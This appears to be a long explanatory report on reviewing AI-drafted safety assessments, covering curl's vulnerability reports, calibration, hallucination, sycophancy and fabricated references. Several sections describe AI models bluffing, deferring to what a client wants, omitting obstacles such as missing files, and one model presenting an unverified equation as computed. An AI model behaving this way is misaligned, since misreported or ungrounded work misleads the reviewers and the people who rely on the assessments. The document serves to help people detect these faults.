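Finding the errors also takes much more effort than generating them. Lee and colleagues' cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a system that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. Liang and Sin had too little industrial data to validate the rows directly. If the system's error rate were in the same range as those of the four older models, a reviewer would have to find between 126 and 162 bad rows among the 200, though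 the system may be much more accurate.

### Seven years of security reports to curl

Figures from real use come from curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Outsiders send the project reports of suspected vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit), and its security team decides whether each one is real. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, has published the results since before most people used AI to write such reports.

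| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | about 6 a month | 15.4% |
| 2025 | about 2 a week | below 5% |
| March and April 2026 | more than 1 a day | 15–16% |

The early figures in Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) are a useful baseline because they show that people sent in many bad reports without much help from AI. Of 477 reports, 19.4% described ordinary bugs and 65.3% described no bug. At the time, curl was paying rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities, which attracted people hoping for easy money. Stenberg wrote that the team could usually dismiss bad reports within minutes, and that the long, good-looking ones caused the trouble.

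The curl project received many more "AI slop" security reports in 2025 than before, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). By early July, only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to be genuine, and Stenberg classed about 20% as slop. Most of the rest did not describe a vulnerability either, and he suspected that AI had a part in many of them. Each report took three or four people at least half an hour, so the team spent at least 30 person-hours for each real vulnerability it found.

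In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg announced that the rewards would stop at the end of January 2026. He reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the share of reports that were confirmed was back to its old level by April, although nearly every report now involved AI. A report was arriving every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. Because both good and bad reports now come from AI users, spotting AI-written text would no longer help the team sort them.

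### Why the reports got better

The AI tools improved at about the same time that curl stopped paying rewards and moved its reports from the platform HackerOne to GitHub, then back again in March.

The change of platform is the least likely explanation, because the good reports arrived on the same platform as the slop. Ending the rewards probably discouraged some people. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem, although other projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Node, had not had a similar rise in reports.

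But driving away bad reporters can raise only the share of reports that are real, not the number of real ones, which rose sharply. The reward programme had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities in almost seven years. The project had confirmed 81 in 2026 alone by that November, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Better tools, and more people who know how to use them, can explain this increase. Developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, though he called his poll unscientific.

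The user's skill seems to have mattered as well as the model. In the autumn of 2025, while still receiving a lot of slop, the team finished reviewing 809 possible issues from two specialised AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were real problems, which the team fixed, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. In one week that December, AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication, while two of the six new reports were obvious slop, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*.

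### Real bugs with the wrong label

In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld its AI model Mythos from general release because of the model's ability to find security flaws. Someone with access used it to examine curl's 178,000 lines of code, and Stenberg received a report listing five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". His team spent several hours checking them and found one real vulnerability, of low severity (*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). Three of the others were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

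According to the report's notes on method, the AI rechecked every finding in the source code before recording it, so "confirmed" meant that the AI had reached the same conclusion twice. Five findings are too few for a reliable error rate, and the same report listed about twenty ordinary bugs with hardly any false alarms.

In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent curl a larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but labelled far too many problems as vulnerabilities. The project had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which accounts for some of the gap between the claimed and confirmed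 numbers.

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five gave it the right label. In SAFARI, the models were likewise better at identifying who was in danger than at rating the danger. The errors can go in opposite directions. The scanner exaggerated, while the SAFARI models dismissed many real risks when they wrote out their reasoning, so a reader can't correct for the errors by adjusting every rating in the same direction.

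Experts also find it hard to tell a vulnerability from a bug. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability, then changed his mind and called it just a bug. He says human reporters misjudge severity too.

All these percentages count false alarms and leave out missed flaws, so they don't show how complete a security report is. The Mythos report in May contained one real vulnerability. By 12 June the curl project had eighteen waiting for its next release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Some of the others may have entered the code after the scan, or the team may already have known about them. In October curl brought forward a release to fix a high-severity flaw, only its third since 2021, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

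### Why a claim that someone can reproduce is easier to check

According to Stenberg, AI-written reports now often come with a good reproducer, a short program or list of commands that triggers the flaw. Making one used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's work. A developer can run it on an unmodified copy of curl and see whether curl crashes or leaks data, regardless of how well the report reads or who wrote it.

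A working reproducer can be very strong evidence that a report is genuine. Suppose one accompanies 95% of reports about real flaws and 1% of reports about imaginary ones, a likelihood ratio of 95. If only 5% of reports are genuine, as in 2025, the odds that a given report is genuine are 1 to 19. A working reproducer raises those odds to 5 to 1, so the probability rises from 5% to 83%.

A reproducer shows that something happens, but people still have to decide whether it matters. Stenberg complains of reports in which an AI has combined curl's options in a sequence that no real user would try. The resulting flaw is reproducible but endangers nobody. Running the code could settle whether a bug existed, but its severity depended on how people use curl, which is probably why so many of the 45 findings were real bugs with the wrong label.

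A rating in a hazard analysis, such as "C1", is even harder to check, because a direct test would need trials with many drivers on a closed road or statistics from accidents in the same situation. In practice, another engineer gives a second opinion, and may make the same assumptions as the first.

An author can break the rating down into claims that someone else can check. If an assessment of the pedestrian case gives only "C1", a reviewer has to redo the analysis to find out whether the rating is right. If the author adds that the driver has 33 metres, the road is dry and the car needs 20 metres to stop, the reviewer can compare the distance and road surface with the scenario and repeat the calculation. Similarly, in a HAZOP, whether the risk of a tank bursting is "low" is a matter of opinion, but a reviewer can check whether the tank has the relief valve that the worksheet lists as a safeguard,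 and when the valve last passed a test.

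## Why do models state conclusions they have no grounds for?

Language models state conclusions without grounds largely because training rewards guessing and agreeing with the user. A guess can be wrong in any direction, but agreement pushes the verdict towards what the person who ordered the assessment hoped for. Models that work on their own with files and tools also sometimes finish a report without mentioning that they couldn't open something they needed.

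### Measuring overconfidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that turn out true. Suppose a model drafts a security report and marks 40 of its claims as 95% certain. A reviewer checks all 40 and finds that 28 (70%) are true, so the model's confidence was 25 percentage points too high.

Most reports would have claims at several levels of confidence. To calculate a single figure, called the expected calibration error, researchers group the claims by stated confidence, measure the size of the gap in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If the same report has another 60 claims marked 70%, and 42 are true, the gap in that group is zero. The error for the whole report is then 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 0, or 10 points.

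A model can get a perfect score on this measure without helping anyone. The report has 70 true claims out of 100, so marking every claim "70%" would bring the error down to zero and leave the reader with no idea which 30 are false. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses constant confidence to show that good calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports two other measures alongside the calibration error:

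- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower is better.
- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

The table compares three ways of marking the same 100 claims.

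| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 claims at 95% (28 true), 60 at 70% (42 true) | 10 points | 0.235 | 0.50 |
| All 100 at 70% (70 true) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 80 at 85% (68 true), 20 at 10% (2 true) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.79 |

Only the last set of labels helps a reviewer decide where to look, because 18 of the 30 false claims are among the 20 marked 10%.

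A reviewer can't calculate these scores for a new report without knowing which claims are true, but a small sample can reveal gross overconfidence. If a reviewer picks ten of the "95%" claims at random and finds that three are false, the label is almost certainly wrong, because if the claims were 95% reliable, a sample of ten would include three or more false ones only about 1% of the time. The reviewer then has good reason to distrust the other 30 claims, but still doesn't know which of them are false.

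### Why a model guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If a person's birthday never appeared in the text, a well-calibrated model would give each day a probability of about 1 in 365. But to state a birthday, the model has to pick one date, and the sentence "Kalai's birthday is 3 July" doesn't show that the model gave that date a probability of only 1 in 365.

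*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argued that models which predict text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. One result from this line of work is that if, for example, 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues generalise the argument by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any base model can do the sorting if it counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

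error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of invalid ones) − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration that they argue is small after pretraining. There are usually far more ways to be wrong than right, so the ratio is small too. If true and false statements of some kind look exactly alike, sorting them is a coin toss with an error rate of a half, and nearly everything the model writes of that kind will be false.

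Much of what makes a safety assessment useful is detail about one site, device or date, which a model can't infer from general text. A model will probably be right that lithium cells can overheat, because thousands of documents mention it. But it can't infer whether the sprinklers in one warehouse delivered 50% or 80% of their rated pressure last Tuesday. Unless the user supplied the test log or the model found it, any figure is a guess. Reviewers should therefore be most suspicious of claims about such details, and ask which document each came from.

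The theorem explains how such errors arise in base models, but not why they remain after developers train those models much further before release. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, so in principle the later training could teach a model to give that answer whenever it is guessing.

### Exams that reward a bluff

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests on which developers compete. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average. If two models can answer the same questions, the one that guesses at the rest gets a higher score than the one that responds "I don't know".

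"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software, and HLE, a set of very hard exam questions. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking scheme may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Some of the benchmarks use language models as markers, which may occasionally mark a wrong bluff correct.

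Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect this score if it answers:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure would gain an average of 0.6 points by answering at the 50% threshold and 0.2 points at 75%, but would lose an average of 1 point at 90%.

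Guessing raises a model's expected score under right-or-wrong grading, because a guess may be correct and an admission of uncertainty earns nothing. It is less certain that this grading is the main reason hallucinations persist. Kalai and colleagues support that claim with an argument and a survey of benchmarks, but not with an experiment showing that different grading produces a different model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and adds another possible cause, that training on human feedback rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct.

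However, incentives seem to matter. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model trained to state its confidence accurately. After training, the model expressed low confidence in most of its errors, and its reasoning was no less accurate. The paper concludes that the pretrained model already contained the information needed to tell weak answers from strong ones, and that training taught it to express this. If that holds more widely, developers can reduce confident errors considerably.

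Access to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

Like these exams, a hazard worksheet can encourage guessing, because it has a box for every rating and an empty box looks like unfinished work. In the SAFARI test of car hazards, one model called a road "straight" although nothing in the scenario supported the word. A reviewer can check whether the template allowed "not known" as an answer and whether the author ever used it. Engineers rarely have complete information about a plant, so a worksheet of 200 rows with no gaps probably contains some guesses.

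### Words, percentages and repeated answers

A model can express confidence in words, as a percentage, or indirectly, by giving the same answer each time someone asks.

Words that express confidence are the hardest to assess, because nobody can check whether "likely" or "confirmed" is calibrated until someone gives it a number. Precise details can also make a claim sound confident. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be more honest. A model can signal uncertainty by leaving out a detail or asking a question.

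Confidence stated as a percentage is easier to test. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions and scored the confidence they stated. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger size and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models beat the human tester, while several did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

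That last result is possible because the Brier score heavily penalizes confident errors. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states a confidence of 25% gets a score of about 0.19. A model that is right 70% of the time but always states 95% gets 0.27, which is worse. The model is right far more often than the guesser, but its stated confidence is much less useful to a reader deciding which answers to check.

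Researchers can also read a probability directly from the model's output instead of asking the model to state one. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports an older study's finding that models trained on human feedback can state confidence figures that are more reliable than these probabilities. This helps reviewers, who often can't see the probabilities.

Asking the same question repeatedly can also show that a model is guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, each of which looked definite on its own. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced a measure of this variation, called semantic entropy, in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The method collects several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how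 spread out the answers are across the groups. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p × ln p over all groups.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the pressure in a sprinkler main. If five answers are 4 bar, three are 6 bar and two are 8 bar, the entropy of the answers is 1.03. It would be zero if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The answers need to be grouped by meaning because "4 bar" and "four bars of pressure" are the same answer.

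If a model's answers to the same question differ, that is good evidence that it is guessing, but consistent answers are only weak evidence that it is right. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and every answer was 2 or 3. The correct number is 1. Filler is also consistent, since a model will warn about overheating cells every time someone asks about a battery warehouse. The Mythos report on curl called its findings "confirmed" on this kind of evidence, and most of them were not vulnerabilities.

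### One label for a whole report

These measurements come mostly from short questions with one right answer, so they don't show how well a model can judge the reliability of a long report. A 30-page assessment might have a single "confidence: high" label on its first page that covers forty claims.

When a report containing 40 claims is labeled "95%", it is often unclear whether the figure applies to each claim or to the whole report. If each claim is 95% likely to be true, a reader should expect two false ones. If the errors are also independent, the chance that all 40 are true is only 13%. The label could therefore be well calibrated for the individual claims but far too high for the report as a whole. Kalai and colleagues face the same problem with open-ended text. Their theory counts a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they acknowledge that it would be natural to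 consider how many it contains.

Neither approach accounts for whether the false claims are decisive. A reviewer is better off asking for a confidence figure and supporting evidence for each decisive claim. The figures may be badly calibrated, but a person can at least check the claims they apply to.

### Training on approval

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to believe or want. Developers don't intend it, but it can result from how they use human judgements in training.

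In the usual training method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the preference model rates highly. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Sharma and colleagues (2023) separated agreement with the user from truthfulness and examined how the preference model can favour answers that match the user's view.

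A small bias among the people comparing answers can make a model agree with users much more often. Suppose these people can't tell which of two risk ratings is correct, and 55% of the time they choose the one that agrees with the user. In the standard statistical model of such choices, the agreeable rating scores ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, points higher. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(0.20/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. With β set at 0.1, a model that agreed half the time before training would agree 88% of the time afterward.

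By the same arithmetic, if people choose the answer that agrees with the user only 45% of the time, the trained model would agree 12% of the time and be needlessly contrary. *EvalSafetyGap* cites work by Shapira and Benade showing that whether training on human feedback makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on the bias in the comparisons.

People in the example couldn't tell which rating was correct, which is worrying for safety work. Someone comparing two answers to a sum can check them, and will probably choose the correct one even if the user wanted the other. A rating such as "moderate risk" is much harder to check, so the choice can depend more on which answer agrees with the user. Sycophancy may therefore be worse in risk ratings than in mathematics, though this is an inference from how the training works, not a measured result.

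### How often models give way

Estimates of sycophancy vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on classification tasks, averaged over ten models. The question contains no new evidence, so it should not change a well-grounded answer. But a reviewer learns little when a model changes its answer after being asked, because the model may only have treated the question as a complaint.

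SycEval, a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues, asked models mathematical and medical questions, then gave them increasingly forceful rebuttals. According to *PARROT* (2025), SycEval's overall rate of sycophancy was about 58%, but most of the changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. The 58% figure therefore makes the models seem more harmful than they were. Models also yielded more often when the rebuttal came before their answer than when it came during the conversation. This is more relevant to commissioned reports, because the author usually knows what the client hopes for before starting work.

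*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tested whether two AI tutors, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, would back down under pressure. They did so in 14.1% of 4,529 replies. This is probably an underestimate, because language models did most of the scoring. When people checked 98 replies that the model judges had agreed were fine, they found ten in which the tutor had backed down. If those 98 were typical, the true rate would be about 22%. GPT-5.2 backed down more often in response to appeals to authority or emotion than to a change of context, while Claude 4.5 did so more often when the context changed.

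All of these models are now out of date, and newer ones may be more or less sycophantic. A reviewer also can't assume that a model that did well on one of these tests will do well on another. *PARROT* reports that correlations between the different parts of Syco-bench, an earlier set of tests, were below 0.3. So a model that corrects a student's algebra may still give in to a client who has already told the tenants when they can move in.

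Sycophancy can also distort measurements of calibration. *PARROT* describes work by Sicilia and colleagues, who found that agreeing with users can sometimes make a model seem better calibrated. This could happen when the users are usually right, because the score would then partly reflect their knowledge. A reviewer whose client is wrong could not rely on such a score.

### The paired test

A more direct way to measure sycophancy in assessments is to give the model the same evidence twice, with opposite hints about the conclusion the user wants. For the battery warehouse, the two requests would be identical, including the plans and sprinkler tests, except for the last sentence. One might end, "We are hoping to open this site on Monday," and the other, "We are hoping to find grounds to close this site." The tester repeats this for many sites and counts how often the verdict changes.

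Some verdicts would change even without a hint, because models don't give the same answer every time. The tester should also run each request twice with identical wording. If the verdict changes for 15 out of 50 sites with opposite hints and for 3 out of 50 with identical requests, the hints probably account for about 12 changes. A version with no hint would show whether the model is swayed more easily towards approval or alarm.

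The hints need careful wording because a changed prompt may contain real evidence, in which case changing the answer is rational (*BASIL*, 2025). "Our fire engineer expects this site to pass" is evidence if the engineer has been there, while "we are hoping to open on Monday" gives no information about the sprinklers. The two hints should also have the same form, because *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites research in which measured sycophancy differed substantially between users' questions and assertions.

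Syco-bench already contains something similar. According to *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), its "mirroring" test measures how far a model's position moves with the user's, and its "attribution bias" test measures whether a model favours an idea because it is the user's own. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that sycophancy tests include opposite user positions as standard and score agreement, correctness and calibration separately.

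Nobody appears to have published a paired test on hazard ratings, risk reports or other safety judgements. This is a serious gap, because the low correlations in Syco-bench suggest that results from tutoring or medical questions may not carry over. The test needs so few resources that any organisation that relies on AI-drafted assessments could run it on a few dozen old cases.

The result would help a reader decide how much weight to give a verdict. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 systems are unsafe. Suppose a grounded assessor passes 95% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones, and a model matches this assessor 70% of the time but follows the client's hint in the other 30%, whatever the evidence. If the client wants approval, the model will pass about 869 safe systems and 44 unsafe ones. Of the systems it calls "acceptable", 4.8% will then be unsafe, compared with 2.3% for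 the grounded assessor.

When the same model answers "unacceptable", there is still a 64% chance that the system is unsafe, because the model gives this verdict only when the evidence supports it, never to please the client. Readers should therefore be more sceptical of verdicts that suit the person who wrote the request, which means they need to see the request. In Birmingham, for example, the advisory group asked the police to justify a recommendation they had already made. Anyone who passes such a request on to a model also tells it which conclusion is wanted.

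A model that rates every site a "moderate risk" will pass the paired test, because opposite hints never change its verdict, but its assessments are useless. The tester should also keep the hint the same and change the evidence, such as by replacing a good sprinkler test result with a bad one. If the verdict stays the same when a decisive fact changes, the assessment isn't grounded.

### Obstacles that go unmentioned

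An assessment can also mislead by omission, even if it contains no guess or concession to the client. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI disclosed that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, as relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the models otherwise performed about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests.

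Suppose someone gives such a model a folder of documents and asks for a fire assessment of the warehouse. The sprinkler test results are missing, but the folder includes a design specification that gives the pressure the sprinklers should deliver. The model reads what is there, writes that the system "is designed to deliver 8 bar to every bay", which is true, and rates the fire risk as acceptable. The reader knows that the folder was supposed to include test results and assumes that the rating takes them into account. But the assessment describes only the sprinklers' design, and nobody has examined the installed sprinklers.

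Most methods for catching a guess would fail here. The report contains no invented figures, and its one reference is to a real specification. If the model ran again with the same folder, it would probably give the same answer, so agreement across samples would look reassuring. The problem is that the report omits the sentence "I could not find the sprinkler test."

A model can also report work it never did. According to the trade publication Forkast, OpenAI's system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, describes the model editing a research draft to present an equation as computed and verified when it was not. The script behind the result assigned the known answer instead of calculating it. Rerunning the script would have produced the same number, so a reviewer would have had to read the code to find the problem.

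Models may state ungrounded conclusions partly because they have an incentive to guess, since a finished report looks better than one that stops at a missing file. If so, clearer instructions should help. OpenAI found that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, but instructions can't guarantee a complete account. The automatic record of which files the model tried to open and which attempts failed is a safer source, because the model doesn't write it.

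An organisation can also test for omissions by removing a file. It could take the sprinkler results out of a complete folder, run the assessment again and compare the two reports. The second report should note that the results are missing, and it should express less confidence in the fire risk rating unless the remaining files are enough to support it. If it gives the same rating with the same confidence and doesn't mention the missing test, the first rating probably wasn't based on the test either.

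## What can checking references and sources establish?

References are usually the easiest part of an assessment to check, because a reviewer can look them up without visiting the site or knowing much about the subject. The reviewer needs to find out whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim that cites it. Software can do most of the checking that sources exist, though it raises a lot of false alarms. Checking that they support the claims takes longer and will probably turn up more errors. Even if every source exists and supports its claim, a report can still contain no evidence about the system it describes.

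### How a program looks for a source

Most reference checkers follow roughly the same steps:

1. Extract the reference list from the document and separate the entries.
2. Parse each entry into a title, authors, a year and, if there is one, an identifier such as a DOI (a permanent code that leads to a publication's web page).
3. Match the title against databases of publications, such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and compare the other details with the closest record.
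4. Search the web for whatever the databases lack.
5. Leave the remaining entries for a person to check by hand.

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates the first four. It accepts a database record only if the titles are similar enough, then has a language model score the match from 0 to 10. If an identifier leads to a real paper with a very different title, a second model reviews the case. The program correctly classified 88.9% of test references as accurate, wrong in some details or nonexistent. Real reference lists may be harder to check, because the researchers made the bad references by having a model alter real ones, and 85% of the originals were easy to find on arXiv, a free online archive of research papers.

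A mistake in the first two steps can look like a fabricated reference by the last step. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same paper, which had reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers could not be traced. That result was largely due to errors in the program, which had copied stray text into DOIs and extracted no references at all from 16 of the papers. None of the 939 references it had flagged turned out to be fabricated. The second audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, nine of them in papers that the first audit had failed to read.

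Databases contain errors too. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined 828 references, all from computing education papers, in which the listed authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records. Of these, 229 were correct in the paper and garbled only in the publisher's data. The team also searched by hand for 464 suspicious references and classed 30 as hallucinated. Thirteen were wholly invented and 17 combined a real title with false details. The search covered papers from 2021 onward, but all 30 came from papers published in 2025 or 2026, so language models are the likely cause.

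A cited source may exist even if a program can't find it. Safety assessments cite government reports, old engineering standards and articles in languages other than English, which are often missing from the databases these programs search.

### How many published references are invented

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many references were fabricated without having to decide which ones. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four large archives: arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (mostly social science) and PubMed Central (medicine). The first three hold preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. A first pass matched 95.1% of the references to a real title. A language model then set aside non-academic sources and cleaned up badly parsed titles. After that, 1.54% had no match, and the team looked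 those up in Google Scholar.

Some references always remained unmatched, mostly because of formatting problems or obscure sources. Their share was fairly steady until late 2022, before many authors used language models, so the researchers treated it as the ordinary error rate and counted only the rise above it as hallucination. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 references had no match before 2023 and 14 have none now. The method attributes 4 in 1,000 to hallucination, but it can't identify which 4 of the 14. A reviewer who picks one of the 14 at random has about a 29% chance of picking a fabricated one.

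The method assumes that ordinary errors have not become more common. If authors now cite more sources that databases don't cover, some of the rise is unrelated to AI. But the rise was larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which supports the researchers' explanation.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. This projects to 146,932 fabricated references for all of 2025. Zhao and colleagues consider the figure conservative, partly because they checked only titles, so a real title with invented authors counted as a match.

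Most of these references were spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. This makes spot checks unreliable. If 2 of a report's 60 references are fabricated and a reviewer looks up 10 at random, the chance of finding at least one is 31%.

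Screening removed few of the fabrications. An estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't routinely audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Publication in a journal is therefore little assurance that anyone looked up the references.

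### Why the counts differ so much

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led another large audit, published in The Lancet, of papers added to PubMed Central's open-access collection from January 2023 to February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

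Zhao and colleagues estimated that PubMed Central gained 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, about twice as many as the Lancet audit found in three years. The difference is probably mainly because the Lancet team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number that the medical database PubMed gives each article it lists. This left out 23% of references, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). An article that doesn't exist has no identifier unless someone invents one or copies it from another article, so the omitted references probably include most of the fabricated ones. The team estimated that 91% of the references it called fabricated really were, but it didn't estimate how many it missed, as Practical Neurology notes. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is therefore a better guide to the scale of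 the problem, though the Lancet count is better evidence that particular papers contain fabrications.

Counts for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, differ as well. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 and found 100 fabricated references in 53 of them (about 1%). *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found at least two likely hallucinated references in about 5% of papers. Its count also included references to real papers with largely wrong author lists, while GPTZero had people confirm each case.

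### What fabricated references look like

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorted GPTZero's 100 references by their most obvious fault. The last column of the table gives the simplest check that would expose each kind of fault.

| Fault | Number | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | 66 | A paper on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" | Searching for the title |
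| Real and false details mixed | 27 | A real paper with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference | Comparing every detail with the record |
| Real identifier, wrong paper | 4 | A link that opens a paper by other people on another subject | Reading the page that opens |
| Unfilled template | 2 | An author called "Firstname Lastname" | Reading the reference |
| Plausible title for a real field | 1 | An article on how language models work, credited to "Nanda, N." | Searching for the title |

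The categories overlap. Ansari, who did all the coding alone, found a misused identifier as a secondary fault in another 29 references. A reviewer who checks only that a link leads to a scientific paper would miss these. One of the wholly invented references had also appeared in an earlier preprint by other authors, who later corrected it. Ansari thinks a model may have learned it from there. If so, a web search could find the same false reference in another paper and seem to confirm it.

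Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, measured how often models invent sources. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in medical papers and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. Overall, 55.4% of the 24,518 responses were fabricated, as were 35.3% of those from the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

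Even when a model cited a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, it listed the authors correctly only about half the time. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually correct and the model had made up the others. This is a less serious fault than inventing a study, because the paper exists and may well support the claim. But someone who had the paper open would probably have copied the names correctly, so a wrong list gives a safety reviewer a reason to check whether the paper says what the report claims.

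### A worked example with 60 references

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free checking tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 good and 33 bad. RefChecker, which Russinovich and colleagues built for their audit, caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones.

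Suppose a risk report has 60 references, 2 of which are fabricated. At those rates, RefChecker will flag both fabricated references (2 × 32/33 ≈ 1.9) and about 29 good ones (58 × 36/71 ≈ 29.4), so about 6% of its 31 flags will be right. The table applies the same calculation to all five tools.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Flags on the list of 60 | Share of flags that are right |
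|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 31 | 6% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 30 | 6% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 25 | 7% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 17 | 6% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 45 | 3% |

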